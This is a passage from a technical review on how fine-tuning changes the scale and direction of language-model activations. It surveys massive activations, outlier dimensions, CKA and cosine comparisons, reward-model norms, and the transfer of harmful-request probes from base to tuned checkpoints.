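| Distance between two inputs in one checkpoint | multiplied by c | can change | unchanged | unchanged |
| Distance between checkpoints for one input | \|c − 1\| · \|h\| | usually above 0 | \|m\| | 2\|h\| sin(θ/2) |
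| Cosine between two inputs in one checkpoint | unchanged | can change | can change | unchanged |
| Cosine between checkpoints for one input | 1 | usually below 1 | usually below 1 | cos θ |
| Linear CKA between checkpoints | 1 | can fall close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

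## Surveys of released base and tuned checkpoints

Fine-tuning is unlikely to turn a model's activations into an exact scaled or rotated copy of the originals, so how much these calculations matter in practice depends on how activations change in real models. Several teams have documented the largest activations in released checkpoints fairly well, but they have published very little on the typical length of activation vectors before and after tuning.

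### The largest activations in Qwen2.5

Chen and colleagues surveyed 27 checkpoints from eight model families, including the 24 they tested for massive activations. The other three are instruct versions of Qwen2.5 models whose base versions are among the 24. The team ran every model on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and reference material. In each model, they measured the embeddings, the residual stream after every layer, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers, the gates inside the feed-forward sublayers, and the output of the final normalization. Their main statistic is the largest absolute value at any of these points.

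Among the three Qwen2.5 pairs, this maximum differed noticeably only at 32B:

| Model size | Base maximum | Instruct maximum | Instruct divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7,968 | 7,968 | 1.000 |
| 7B | 13,248 | 13,312 | 1.005 |
| 32B | 30,848 | 22,144 | 0.718 |

The increase at 7B, from 13,248 to 13,312, may be just rounding. The published peaks are all values that can be represented in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many developers use to run their models. Between 8,192 and 16,384, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 64, so 13,248 and 13,312 are neighbouring values.

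The drop at 32B, from 30,848 to 22,144, is too large for that, but it does not mean that the whole model's activations shrank. For each base model, Chen and colleagues also list the peak at one representative layer, chosen where possible to include a value that passes the test for massive activations. In the 32B base model that peak is 22,144, exactly the instruct model's maximum. Most likely, the base model has a plateau at about 22,144 and a higher peak at another layer, and the instruct model has lost only the higher peak. Uniform shrinkage would have lowered the plateau to about 15,900.

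The layer-by-layer data support this explanation. At all three sizes, the peaks in the middle layers changed by no more than about 0.5%, and the main changes were in the late layers. The vision-language version of the 32B model also has a maximum of 22,144, so the plateau seems to have persisted through a different kind of further training. But the vision-language version of the 7B model peaks at 8,256, well below the base model's 13,248, so this isn't a general rule.

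The result of comparing the two 32B models therefore depends on the layer. A researcher would see almost no change in the largest activation at a middle layer, but a drop of at least 28% at the layer where the base model peaks.

Differences between model families are far larger. Among models of roughly 30 billion parameters, the maximum ranges from 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 696,320 in the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B, a factor of more than 5,000. Longer pretraining also has an effect about as large as the one seen at 32B. In Ling-mini, the maximum rose by a factor of 1.34 between 5 trillion and 20 trillion training tokens.

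If all activations shrank by a factor of 1.4, the probe in the earlier example would miss the harmful prompt, even though 1.4 is small compared with 5,000.

### Maximum values and typical norms

Chen and colleagues chose the maximum activation because it determines the range that a low-precision version of a model has to cover. It is a poor measure of scale drift, however, because it comes from one coordinate of one token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the five largest values are all 13,248, as one would expect if a nearly constant value recurs in many texts. Fine-tuning could make every ordinary activation vector 20% longer without changing that value.

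*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured the norm of the first token's whole activation vector in Llama-3.2-3B. The norm was about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, around 14 times the typical norm later in the text, which would therefore be about 42. It was exactly the same for all eight prompts, because each began with the same special token and a token at the first position has no earlier tokens to attend to. If fine-tuning raised the typical norm from 42 to 51, the change could be completely absent from a survey of maxima.

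The survey's own data contain similar mismatches between peak and ordinary values. At their representative layers, Qwen3-1.7B has a lower peak than Qwen3-8B (14,208 versus 17,664) but much larger ordinary values. The cut-off for the largest 10% of values is 52.5 in the smaller model and 1.32 in the larger one. In Ling-mini, the peak rose by 7% between 15 trillion and 20 trillion training tokens, while the median absolute value in the vector that contains the peak fell from 4.06 to 1.32. The representative layer can differ between checkpoints, which may explain some of these contrasts, but even so, the ordinary values could not have been predicted from the peaks.

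### Massive activations in earlier chat models

The stability of Qwen2.5's middle layers agrees with an older result. In 2024, Sun and colleagues looked for massive activations in the chat versions of LLaMA2-7B and 13B and in the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. In the LLaMA2 models and Mistral-7B, the massive activations had largely the same positions and values as in the base models.

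Mixtral was an exception. In its base version, the newline is one of the tokens with massive activations, but in the instruct version it no longer has them. The team did not investigate why.

This evidence is more limited than the later survey's because it consists of plots for a few short inputs. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because the team lists version 0.1 for the base model and version 0.2 for the instruct model, so the two differ by more than instruction tuning. The Mixtral result is still a useful warning about averaging over tokens. A token that loses a massive activation can lose most of its norm, so the average norm over a text with many newlines could fall sharply even if the activations of all other tokens stayed the same.

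### Text, templates and first tokens

How much a base model differs from its tuned version can depend on the input text. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B. For each text in a collection, they found the ten other texts whose last-token activations were closest by cosine distance, then counted how many of these neighbours a layer of one model shared with a layer of the other.

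Corresponding layers of the two models agreed well at all depths on 2,048 web texts, but agreement in the later layers was much lower on prompts from an instruction-following test. Because the measure uses cosines, it gives no information about norms. Uniform scaling therefore cannot explain the lower agreement, though a change in a few large coordinates could.

Chen and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 models on text from a pretraining-style corpus, the kind of text on which the two Gemma models were most alike. So on the requests that users send, the late layers of the Qwen2.5 instruct models may differ more from their base versions than Chen and colleagues measured.

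Differences in prompt format make base and tuned checkpoints hard to compare. Tuned models normally receive requests in a chat template, which marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens that base models may not be able to use. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so the base model received plain prompts and the instruct model received chat-formatted ones. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the instruct model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template. Comparing activation norms in the same way would have the same problem.

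Even one special token can change which tokens carry massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when the beginning-of-sequence token is placed at the start of a text in Mistral-7B, that token has massive activations and the first delimiter no longer does. When the special token comes after the first delimiter, both have massive activations. Sun and colleagues likewise found that adding this token at the start moved some of Mixtral's massive activations to it, but did not change their positions in LLaMA2-7B and 13B. They left the token out of their main experiments, so it does not explain the missing newline activations in Mixtral's instruct version. But a researcher who gave a base model plain text and a tuned model a template that starts with this token could see massive activations disappear from a delimiter and wrongly attribute the change to tuning.

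Prompt length also affects the mean norm. In the Llama-3.2-3B figures above, the first token has a norm of 594 and the others have norms of about 42, so the mean over a 20-token prompt is about 70. If a chat template lengthens the prompt to 60 tokens, the mean falls 26% to about 51, with no change to the model's weights. The median is about 42 in both cases.

Leaving out the first token can reverse a finding. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that Gemma-3-12b was the only model whose effective depth exceeded the reference value under the default measurement. Its effective depth was 17% above the reference value under that measurement, but 27% to 42% below it under every alternative treatment of the first token and of norms.

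Researchers who compare checkpoints should give both models the same tokens at least once, and report the first token separately from the rest. Also running the tuned model with its own template shows how it behaves in normal use, but the difference between the two models then includes the template's effect. The test texts should include instructions as well, because a survey that uses only web text may miss the inputs on which tuning has the largest effect.

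### Changes between successive training stages

Most developers release only a base model and a finished chat model, but Olmo 3 has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three of them for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first was taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the second after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The third is the final model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

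The study gave all three checkpoints the same worked solutions to addition problems and read the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32. It focused on 30 steps in which the solution adds a carried digit, as in "8 + 1 (carry) = 9". For the same token in an earlier checkpoint a and a later checkpoint b, the change is

100 × |h_b − h_a| / |h_a|

The largest changes were at layer 23, just before the carried digit. The activations changed much more from SFT to DPO than from DPO to the final model.

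This percentage mixes scale and direction, as Euclidean distance always does. The denominator also affects comparisons between stages. If DPO made the activations 20% longer, the same absolute change at a later stage would give a percentage one sixth smaller.

Dalton appears to have measured more than a uniform change of scale. Uniform scaling would change the activations by the same percentage at every token in a layer, but the changes were concentrated at particular tokens. Dalton also converted the activations into predicted token probabilities, using a fixed linear map followed by the model's final normalization and output layer. The normalization removes uniform scaling, yet the differences between these predictions followed the same pattern as the raw changes, so at least part of the change was probably in direction. The conversion is only approximate, because its linear map was fitted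 to the Olmo base model on general text.

The small change in the last stage is consistent with other cases in which reinforcement learning left a checkpoint almost identical to its predecessor. It does not show that DPO generally changes activations more than reinforcement learning does, because the two stages used different data and training settings. Dalton also selected the 30 steps because they strongly influenced the models' later predictions, so they may not represent ordinary text.

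### Direct measurements of norms

Few studies report mean or median residual norms at each layer for a base model and its chat version on the same text, though these measurements would answer much of the question of how fine-tuning changes activation scale. The closest studies mostly report how much norms vary within a model.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) includes an 8-billion-parameter Llama in both base and instruct form. Its tables give the coefficient of variation of the activation norms (their standard deviation divided by their mean) at a layer three quarters of the way through each network. The base model's norms varied more than the instruct model's when the models generated text freely, especially in later layers. That difference may come partly from the text, since each model wrote its own. The paper also plots mean norms by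 layer but does not tabulate them.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 base and instruction-tuned models and found that residual-stream norms tend to fall within a narrow range around their average, as the lengths of random vectors do in high-dimensional spaces. This supports the view that models store information mainly in the direction of their activations. It does not rule out scale drift, because the relative spread of the norms stays the same if they all grow by the same factor. For example, norms of 40 and 60 have the same coefficient of variation as norms of 48 and 72.

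Other studies compare norms between model families. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found high first-layer norms in StarCoder and Pythia, the lowest in OpenLLaMA, and similar values across three generations of OLMo. The paper suggests that OLMo's similar values reflect an inherited training recipe. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied three base models and, because their norms varied so widely, repeated every analysis with all activations rescaled to length 1. Neither result shows how much tuning changes a given model's norms.

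A researcher could easily fill this gap by running both checkpoints on the same tokens and recording the median norm at each layer, leaving out the first token. Surveys like that of Chen and colleagues already collect the root-mean-square value at every measuring point, which gives an average norm directly, but that average includes the extreme tokens.

### Undisclosed differences between published pairs

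Even a complete table of norms would not show which stage of training caused a change. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower late-layer peaks to supervised fine-tuning, but note that public instruct models may also have gone through reinforcement learning or DPO on data that outsiders cannot inspect. The loss of the peak in the 32B model could have come from any of these stages. Their comparison, which they describe as observational, covers three base–instruct pairs from one model family.

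How much fine-tuning changes the weights varies widely between published pairs of base and tuned models. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measured the change in each transformer block's weights relative to the size of the original weights. The average was 0.6% for Mistral v0.3, 4.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and between 11% and 16% for the Llama-3.2 models. Qwen models with fewer than a billion parameters changed three to four times as much as those with 3 billion or more, and the first generation of Gemma changed roughly ten times as much as the second. The paper suggests that heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback explains the Llama-3.2 result, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the weights alone.

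Changes in the weights also don't translate directly into changes in activation scale. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overall size of the gains in each normalization layer fluctuated after post-training, while their pattern stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 1 between base and tuned gains. But this cosine depends mostly on the larger gains, so it would hardly change if tuning raised the very small gain on one outlier coordinate by half, as in the earlier example.

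Tuning can also confound comparisons between model generations. The maximum activation rises from 157,696 in Gemma 2 27B to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B, but the Gemma 2 checkpoint in the survey is a base model and the Gemma 3 checkpoint is instruction-tuned. Chen and colleagues therefore caution against reading the increase as a change between base models. To measure how much tuning contributes to such a difference, researchers need to start from a single checkpoint and change only the training method.

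## Controlled fine-tuning runs: outlier dimensions, norms and similarity scores

Few teams have measured activation norms on the same text before and after fine-tuning a model on known data. More have measured outlier dimensions, cosine similarity or CKA, and their results show which of the distortions derived above occur in practice.

### Outlier dimensions before and after classification training

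In 2023, Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on five two-way classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. Four of the models are encoders, which read a text in both directions, and four are decoders, which predict the next token as current chat models do. They repeated every run with four random seeds. For each sentence, they took one vector from the final layer, then measured how much each coordinate varied across the validation sentences.

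| Model | Type | Largest variance before | Largest variance after | Outlier dimensions before | Outlier dimensions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | encoder | 0.10 | 4.87 | 2 | 62 |
| ALBERT | encoder | 3.74 | 9.30 | 3 | 60 |
| DistilBERT | encoder | 0.04 | 4.68 | 3 | 25 |
| RoBERTa | encoder | 0.02 | 13.45 | 4 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 619.18 | 3,511.82 | 6 | 8 |
| Pythia-70M | decoder | 13.49 | 61.54 | 2 | 4 |
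| Pythia-160M | decoder | 32.71 | 9.85 | 35 | 27 |
| Pythia-410M | decoder | 12.15 | 6.48 | 11 | 129 |

Outlier dimensions mostly persisted. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions before fine-tuning were still outliers afterwards, and in GPT-2 and RoBERTa some dimensions were outliers in every run. The pattern was weaker in the Pythia models. In the two smallest, no dimension was an outlier in more than 70% of runs.

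If no dimension in Pythia-160M qualified in more than 70% of runs, the 27 in the last column must include every dimension that qualified at least once in 20 runs. The rise from 2 to 62 in BERT therefore comes partly from comparing 20 pooled tuned models with a single base model.

The largest variance grew in six models and fell in two, so classification training has no consistent effect on it, even among decoders. Because the variances are absolute, they can't by themselves distinguish growth in an outlier dimension from growth in the whole vector. For example, if every activation vector in GPT-2 became 2.4 times as long, its largest variance would rise by the observed factor of 5.7.

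But in GPT-2, the mean value of the outlier dimensions fell while their variance grew. Uniform scaling would have raised both. The smaller mean tends to lower the cosine similarity between inputs, and the larger variance gives these dimensions more weight in CKA.

### The case against deleting outliers

Rudman and colleagues then tested how well a single coordinate could do the task alone. For each fine-tuned model, they found the coordinate with the highest variance across 500 training sentences and computed its mean. They tried thresholds from 50 below that mean to 50 above it, in steps of 0.5, and applied the one with the best training accuracy to the validation data.

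In GPT-2, this one coordinate came within about 3% of the full model's accuracy on average. On film reviews it scored 91.69%, against 91.77% for the full model. The average drop in accuracy was 6% in ALBERT and between 7% and 13% in the Pythia models, but 16% in BERT and 19% in DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

In the models where the highest-variance coordinate failed, other high-variance coordinates still did well. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance in BERT lost 0.56%. Across tasks, the best single coordinate lost an average of 1.5% in BERT and 0.4% in RoBERTa, and it typically had higher variance than more than 90% of the others. Picking the best of 768 coordinates after the fact somewhat understates these losses.

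This is a strong argument against simply deleting outliers before a comparison. Suppose a researcher drops the five highest-variance coordinates and then computes CKA between GPT-2 before and after training on film reviews. One of the dropped coordinates, by itself, classifies the reviews almost as well as the whole model. The change from training may then look small in the CKA score, because the researcher discarded a large part of it.

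Although one coordinate is enough for the task, the task may not need it, because the remaining coordinates may contain the same information. Rudman and colleagues did not delete the coordinate and retest, so their experiment doesn't show how much a comparison would lose without it. The result still shows that high variance is a poor reason to treat a coordinate as noise.

All eight models are small, and every task ended in a classifier that read a single vector. Instruction tuning seems to change outliers less. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that outliers in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B had nearly the same locations and sizes as those in the instruction-tuned versions, which agrees with the earlier plots by Sun and colleagues. Chat models therefore may not all show an increase as large as GPT-2's.

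### High raw cosines and low latent cosines in Gemma 3

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) followed a more recent model, Gemma 3 1B IT, through training. Google had already instruction-tuned this model, so the runs measure a second round of tuning, not the step from base to chat model. Chopra updated all weights on one task at a time, with 2,000 examples for three tasks and 50 for tool calling, and compared activations on held-out examples at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.

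Chopra computed two cosines for each token. The raw cosine compares the activation vectors before and after training. The latent cosine compares the outputs of a sparse autoencoder that Google had trained on the starting model. The table shows both cosines at layer 22 and the share of the change that lay along the single largest direction.

| Training task | Raw cosine, layer 22 | Latent cosine, layer 22 | Largest direction, layer 7 | Largest direction, layer 22 |
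|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (logical inference) | 0.960 | 0.557 | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.968 | 0.708 | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak (refusals) | 0.980 | 0.707 | 89.3% | 20.3% |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 | 74.8% | 17.7% |

The paper concludes that meaning changes substantially even when raw activations stay stable. (Its introduction gives a latent cosine of 0.509 for MultiNLI, but the full results give 0.557.) There are several reasons to doubt that the gap between the two columns measures such a change.

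A cosine similarity of 0.960 does not indicate especially high stability. It corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, which puts two vectors of equal length 28% of that length apart.

A shared component can also inflate the raw cosine. Suppose part of each activation stays the same during training and accounts for a share s of its squared length. If the rest has a cosine of r, the overall cosine is

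s + (1 − s) · r

With s = 0.91 and r = 0.557, this gives 0.960. If a constant offset and a few outlier coordinates made up 91% of the squared length, the rest of the activation would have changed as much as the latents did, and the two measurements would agree. Chopra does not report this share. A high share is plausible because peaks in the Gemma 3 family can be enormous, as Chen and colleagues found when they surveyed the 27B model.

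The latent cosine has the opposite problem, because it can exaggerate tiny changes. These autoencoders set a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. For example, if two latents have thresholds of 1 and inputs of 1.02 and 0.98, only the first is active. If training changes the inputs to 0.98 and 1.02, only the second is active. The cosine between the inputs before and after training is 0.999, but the cosine between the latents is 0.

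Thresholds also make the latent cosine sensitive to activation scale. If training shortened every activation by 5%, the raw cosine would be exactly 1, but latents just above their thresholds would switch off. Chopra reports no norms, so scale drift could account for some of the gap.

The encoder also subtracts a learned offset from each activation before decomposing it. If that offset is close to the mean activation, as it often is, the latent cosine is already partly centred while the raw cosine is not. A fairer comparison, which Chopra did not try, would subtract the mean from the raw activations or standardize each coordinate before computing the cosine. Another check would be to add random noise until the raw cosine reached 0.960 and see how far the latent cosine fell.

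The results still show evidence of real change. Both cosines fall most at layer 22, and both are lowest after MultiNLI training. Most of the change in the raw activations came early. After 400 of the 2,000 MultiNLI examples, the raw cosine at layer 22 was already 0.971, an angle of about 14 degrees, compared with 16 degrees after all 2,000.

### Change along a single direction

To find out where the activations had moved, Chopra subtracted each token's old activation from its new one, centred the differences and computed their principal components. At layer 7, one direction carried 68% to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. At layer 22, no direction carried more than 33%.

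The paper interprets the early-layer result as a broad shift in context. Since Chopra had removed the average difference, different tokens must have moved along the direction by different amounts, rather than all shifting equally.

A change of scale in a few tokens would produce the same pattern. Suppose one token in 100 moves 30 units along one direction, and each of the other 99 moves 1 unit in its own direction. The variance is about 8.9 along the first direction and about 1 along all the others combined, so the first direction accounts for about 90% of the total variance. Training could produce this pattern by slightly changing the size of a massive activation at the start of each text.

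Chopra did not report the result with first tokens excluded, or whether the main direction coincided with an outlier coordinate. Without these checks, the data fit both the explanation that fine-tuning acts along one direction at layer 7 and the explanation that it resizes a few very large activations there.

### Norms in two reward models

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) directly reports norms for reward models, which score a reply with a single number and supply the training signal for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The score is the dot product of the activation at the reply's last token and a list of weights called the head.

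The team started from two public reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B. In separate runs, they trained each model to prefer harmful medical advice or harmful financial advice, using 1,000 pairs of replies. In a control run, both replies were medically sound and the model learned to prefer the politer one. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The table gives the average activation norm at the last token for 799 new pairs, and the angle between the activations for the harmful and sound replies to the same question.

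| Model | Training | Norm, harmful replies | Norm, sound replies | Angle between replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 146.4 | 146.7 | 27.6° |
| Llama | politeness control | 145.6 | 145.5 | 4.0° |
| Llama | harmful medical | 145.6 | 145.7 | 3.6° |
| Llama | harmful financial | 145.6 | 145.6 | 4.0° |
| Qwen | none | 136.6 | 137.3 | 31.3° |
| Qwen | politeness control | 131.4 | 128.9 | 8.0° |
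| Qwen | harmful medical | 132.2 | 133.6 | 11.8° |
| Qwen | harmful financial | 129.4 | 130.9 | 11.7° |

Every norm in Llama stayed within 1% of its original value, while norms in Qwen fell by 3% to 6%. The activations in both models became much closer to parallel. Puri and Prakash describe the change that inverted the preference as pure rotation.

However, these norms are poor evidence about scale drift because the activations almost certainly come from after the final normalization. The paper does not name that step, but it defines the activation as the head's input, and the head replaces the usual output layer. In Llama and Qwen3, the output layer's input is the result of the final RMSNorm. Multiplying the published norms, cosines and head length gives an average score difference of −37.1 for the original Llama reward model, which matches the reported −37.06 and confirms that these activations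 are the head's inputs.

RMSNorm scales every vector of 4,096 coordinates to a length of 64 before it applies the gains. LoRA changed only the attention and feed-forward weights, so the gains stayed the same. The length after the gains could therefore vary only with how much of the vector's direction lay in coordinates with large gains. The table would look the same even if the residual stream had doubled in length before this step.

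The smaller angles matter because the scores depend on them. In the Llama control run, the average score difference between harmful and sound replies shrank from 37.1 to 3.0. We can't tell why from the angle alone. The model may have lost some of the distinction between the replies, or a component shared by all replies may have grown in the residual stream. In the second case, the normalization would have shrunk everything else, as in the earlier example with one large coordinate.

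The control run is the most useful part of the design for anyone comparing checkpoints. It trained the model on politeness, which made harmful and sound replies look alike, as the harmful runs did, although the model still preferred the sound reply in about 90% of pairs. With only the harmful runs, a researcher would probably conclude that learning to prefer harm makes the replies look alike.

Fine-tuning also changed the rankings of replies much less than the scale of their scores. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the two harmful Llama runs lost about 5 points of overall accuracy, while the spread of their scores shrank by a factor of 3 to 6. This would have little effect on a system that picks the highest-scoring reply, but it would considerably change the behavior of one that rejects every reply below a fixed score.

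Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same harmful pairs. In the Llama model, DPO increased the angle between replies from 19 degrees to between 51 and 56, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 8 or 9. Since the data was the same, the training objective determined whether activations moved together or apart. They report no norms for these runs, or for two others that updated all of the reward model's weights and reduced the angle about as much as LoRA did.

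### Norms in a model without a final normalization

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) avoids the problem of the final normalization because its model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, does not rescale vectors just before the output layer, so their length can change. Wu trained the model on seven tasks in succession, each on word forms in a different language, such as Navajo or Albanian. One run kept training a single LoRA adapter. Another trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the weights. A third updated only the model's lookup table of short token sequences.

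Wu compared activations after seven tasks, using maths and code problems that were not in the training data. With the single LoRA addition, the overall norm fell to 0.83 of its original value on maths but stayed at 1.00 on code. With merged additions, the ratios were 0.93 on maths and 0.96 on code. With the lookup table, both norms stayed within 1% of their original values.

Because fine-tuning affects maths and code differently, a correction that uses one number per checkpoint can't be right for both. Dividing all activations by 0.83 would restore the norm on maths but make every code activation 20% too long. A factor estimated on a mixture of texts would be wrong for both.

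Wu splits the squared change into a part from length and a part from direction, using the formula derived above for Euclidean distance. Direction accounted for more than 96% of the squared change in every run. In the run with the single LoRA addition, the average cosine on maths was only 0.45, and almost any change in length would look small next to such a large rotation. But a 17% fall in norm could still push some probe scores below a fixed threshold.

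CKA ranked the runs differently from the direct measurements. On maths, activations moved by 97% of their original size with the single addition and by 64% with merged ones, yet CKA was higher for the single addition (0.37) than for the merged ones (0.13). A score of 0.13 is very low for 128 problems. Because of the bias described earlier, unrelated activations with 2,560 coordinates that varied equally in all directions would score about 0.95 on so few inputs. If Wu used the standard estimator, a few high-variance directions probably determined the score.

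The size of the change also did not indicate damage. Maths accuracy fell from 55% to 25% in the run with the single addition, which changed most, largely because the automatic checker could read fewer of its final answers. The run with merged additions also changed a lot, but its accuracy rose to 73%. Wu used one random seed and one order of tasks. A second set of runs, on Llama-3-8B, measured activations after the final RMSNorm, so it cannot confirm the result for norms.

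### What causes activation scale to change

The clearest causal evidence comes from pretraining. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model until its activations were near their largest, then continued with and without weight decay. The median activation size kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined on its normal schedule. Across runs, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halved the peak.

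McClendon and colleagues attribute the peak to a balance between the optimizer's updates, which enlarge the weights that write to a large coordinate, and weight decay, which shrinks them. The later decline is harder to explain, because the activation shrank even as the norm of those weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and the team did not find out why.

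Weight decay probably has much less effect in short fine-tuning runs. At each step it shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Over the 40,000 steps of the 51-million-parameter run, it would have shrunk the weights by about 73% if the updates had not offset it. Over the 63 steps that Puri and Prakash used, with their much lower learning rate and decay, the total shrinkage is below 0.001%, and in a LoRA run it applies only to the small trained addition. Wu used no weight decay and one norm still fell by 17%, so something else must be able to change activation scale during fine-tuning.

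In *PLoP*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025) propose a mechanism with the opposite effect, in which a weight matrix aligns with its inputs as it learns, so its outputs grow even if its weights do not. They analyse a simplified form of the Adam optimizer in which every step moves the output by a fixed amount. Early in training, successive steps point in similar directions and add up, so the squared length of the output grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

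Hayou and colleagues used a three-layer linear network, and most of the growth in layer outputs came in the first 200 of 300 steps. Random inputs of the same norm produced no such growth, which rules out larger weights as the explanation. If the same thing happens in fine-tuning, layer outputs should grow most on text that resembles the training data, and scale drift would again depend on the text. But they trained the network from scratch and measured the outputs of individual weight matrices. Nobody has shown that the effect increases the norm of the residual stream in a fine-tuned language model.

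LoRA and full fine-tuning may change activation scale by different amounts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares them in reinforcement learning and reports that LoRA changed the weights about a seventh as much. LoRA also left the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization gains unchanged, while full fine-tuning altered them. Because the gains stay the same in a LoRA run of this kind, any change in a sublayer's input must come from the residual stream. But norms fell 17% in Wu's LoRA run, so a smaller change in the weights does not guarantee a smaller change in norms.

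A fair test would also have to vary the learning rate. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. When they gave each method the learning rate best for the new task, LoRA appeared to preserve more of the model's earlier knowledge. When they included lower learning rates, there was always a full fine-tuning run that learned at least as much as LoRA and forgot less. Comparing norms at one learning rate per method could mislead in the same way.

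The choice of optimizer may matter too. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining with AdamW concentrated activations in fewer coordinates than pretraining with Muon, a newer optimizer. They did not measure norms after fine-tuning, and none of the other experiments described here compared residual-stream norms across learning rates, across optimizers, or between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

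## Probe transfer tests

Applying a base model's probe, unchanged, to a tuned model tests whether the probe still ranks inputs correctly and whether its old threshold still gives the same error rates. AUC measures only the ranking, which uniform scaling and mean shifts do not change.

### A harmful-request probe on eight tuned models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied each probe to two models made from that base. One was a distilled model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned without reinforcement learning on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The other was the instruction-tuned version made by the base model's developer.

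The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. The best text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 on their own base models.

Tsatsos averaged each prompt's residual stream over the last eight tokens at one layer, standardized each coordinate and fitted a logistic regression probe. To test transfer, Tsatsos applied the base model's probe to the tuned model's activations, keeping the probe's weights and offset and the base model's means and standard deviations. All the models received the same raw text without a chat template, so differences in format cannot explain the results.

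Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, keeping each safe type with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Each probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, with each group held out in turn, so no probe was trained on the type of wording it was tested on. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the training groups. Any two of the eight runs share six training groups, so their results are not independent, and Tsatsos warns that the confidence intervals are too narrow.

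A further check tested the probes on 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark for whether models refuse too much. None of these prompts were used in training, and each probe was trained on all of XSTest at one fixed layer. The table gives the change in AUC when the probe trained on the base model is applied to the tuned model. It also gives the rotation of the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

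| Base model | Tuned model | Rotation | AUC change, XSTest | AUC change, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruct | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruct | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruct | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
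| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruct | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The AUC changes are small, and most are gains. But comparing the transferred probe's AUC with its AUC on the base model understates the loss from transfer, because the tuned models' activations are easier to classify. On XSTest, probes trained and tested on the tuned model had higher AUCs than probes trained and tested on the base model in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found the same pattern for truthfulness in OLMo-3, where probes on post-trained checkpoints made fewer errors than probes on the base model at every amount of training data.

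The transferred probe had a lower AUC than the tuned model's own probe in all eight cases on XSTest, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, it was about 0.06 lower on the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, even though the transferred probe scored higher on both than on their base models. An auditor who reused the base probe would have lost no accuracy relative to the base model but would have missed the improvement from retraining the probe.

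The probes also outperformed the text-only classifier by much less on OR-Bench (0.03 to 0.20), so part of what transferred is probably sensitivity to text that looks harmful.

### Rotation and retained separation

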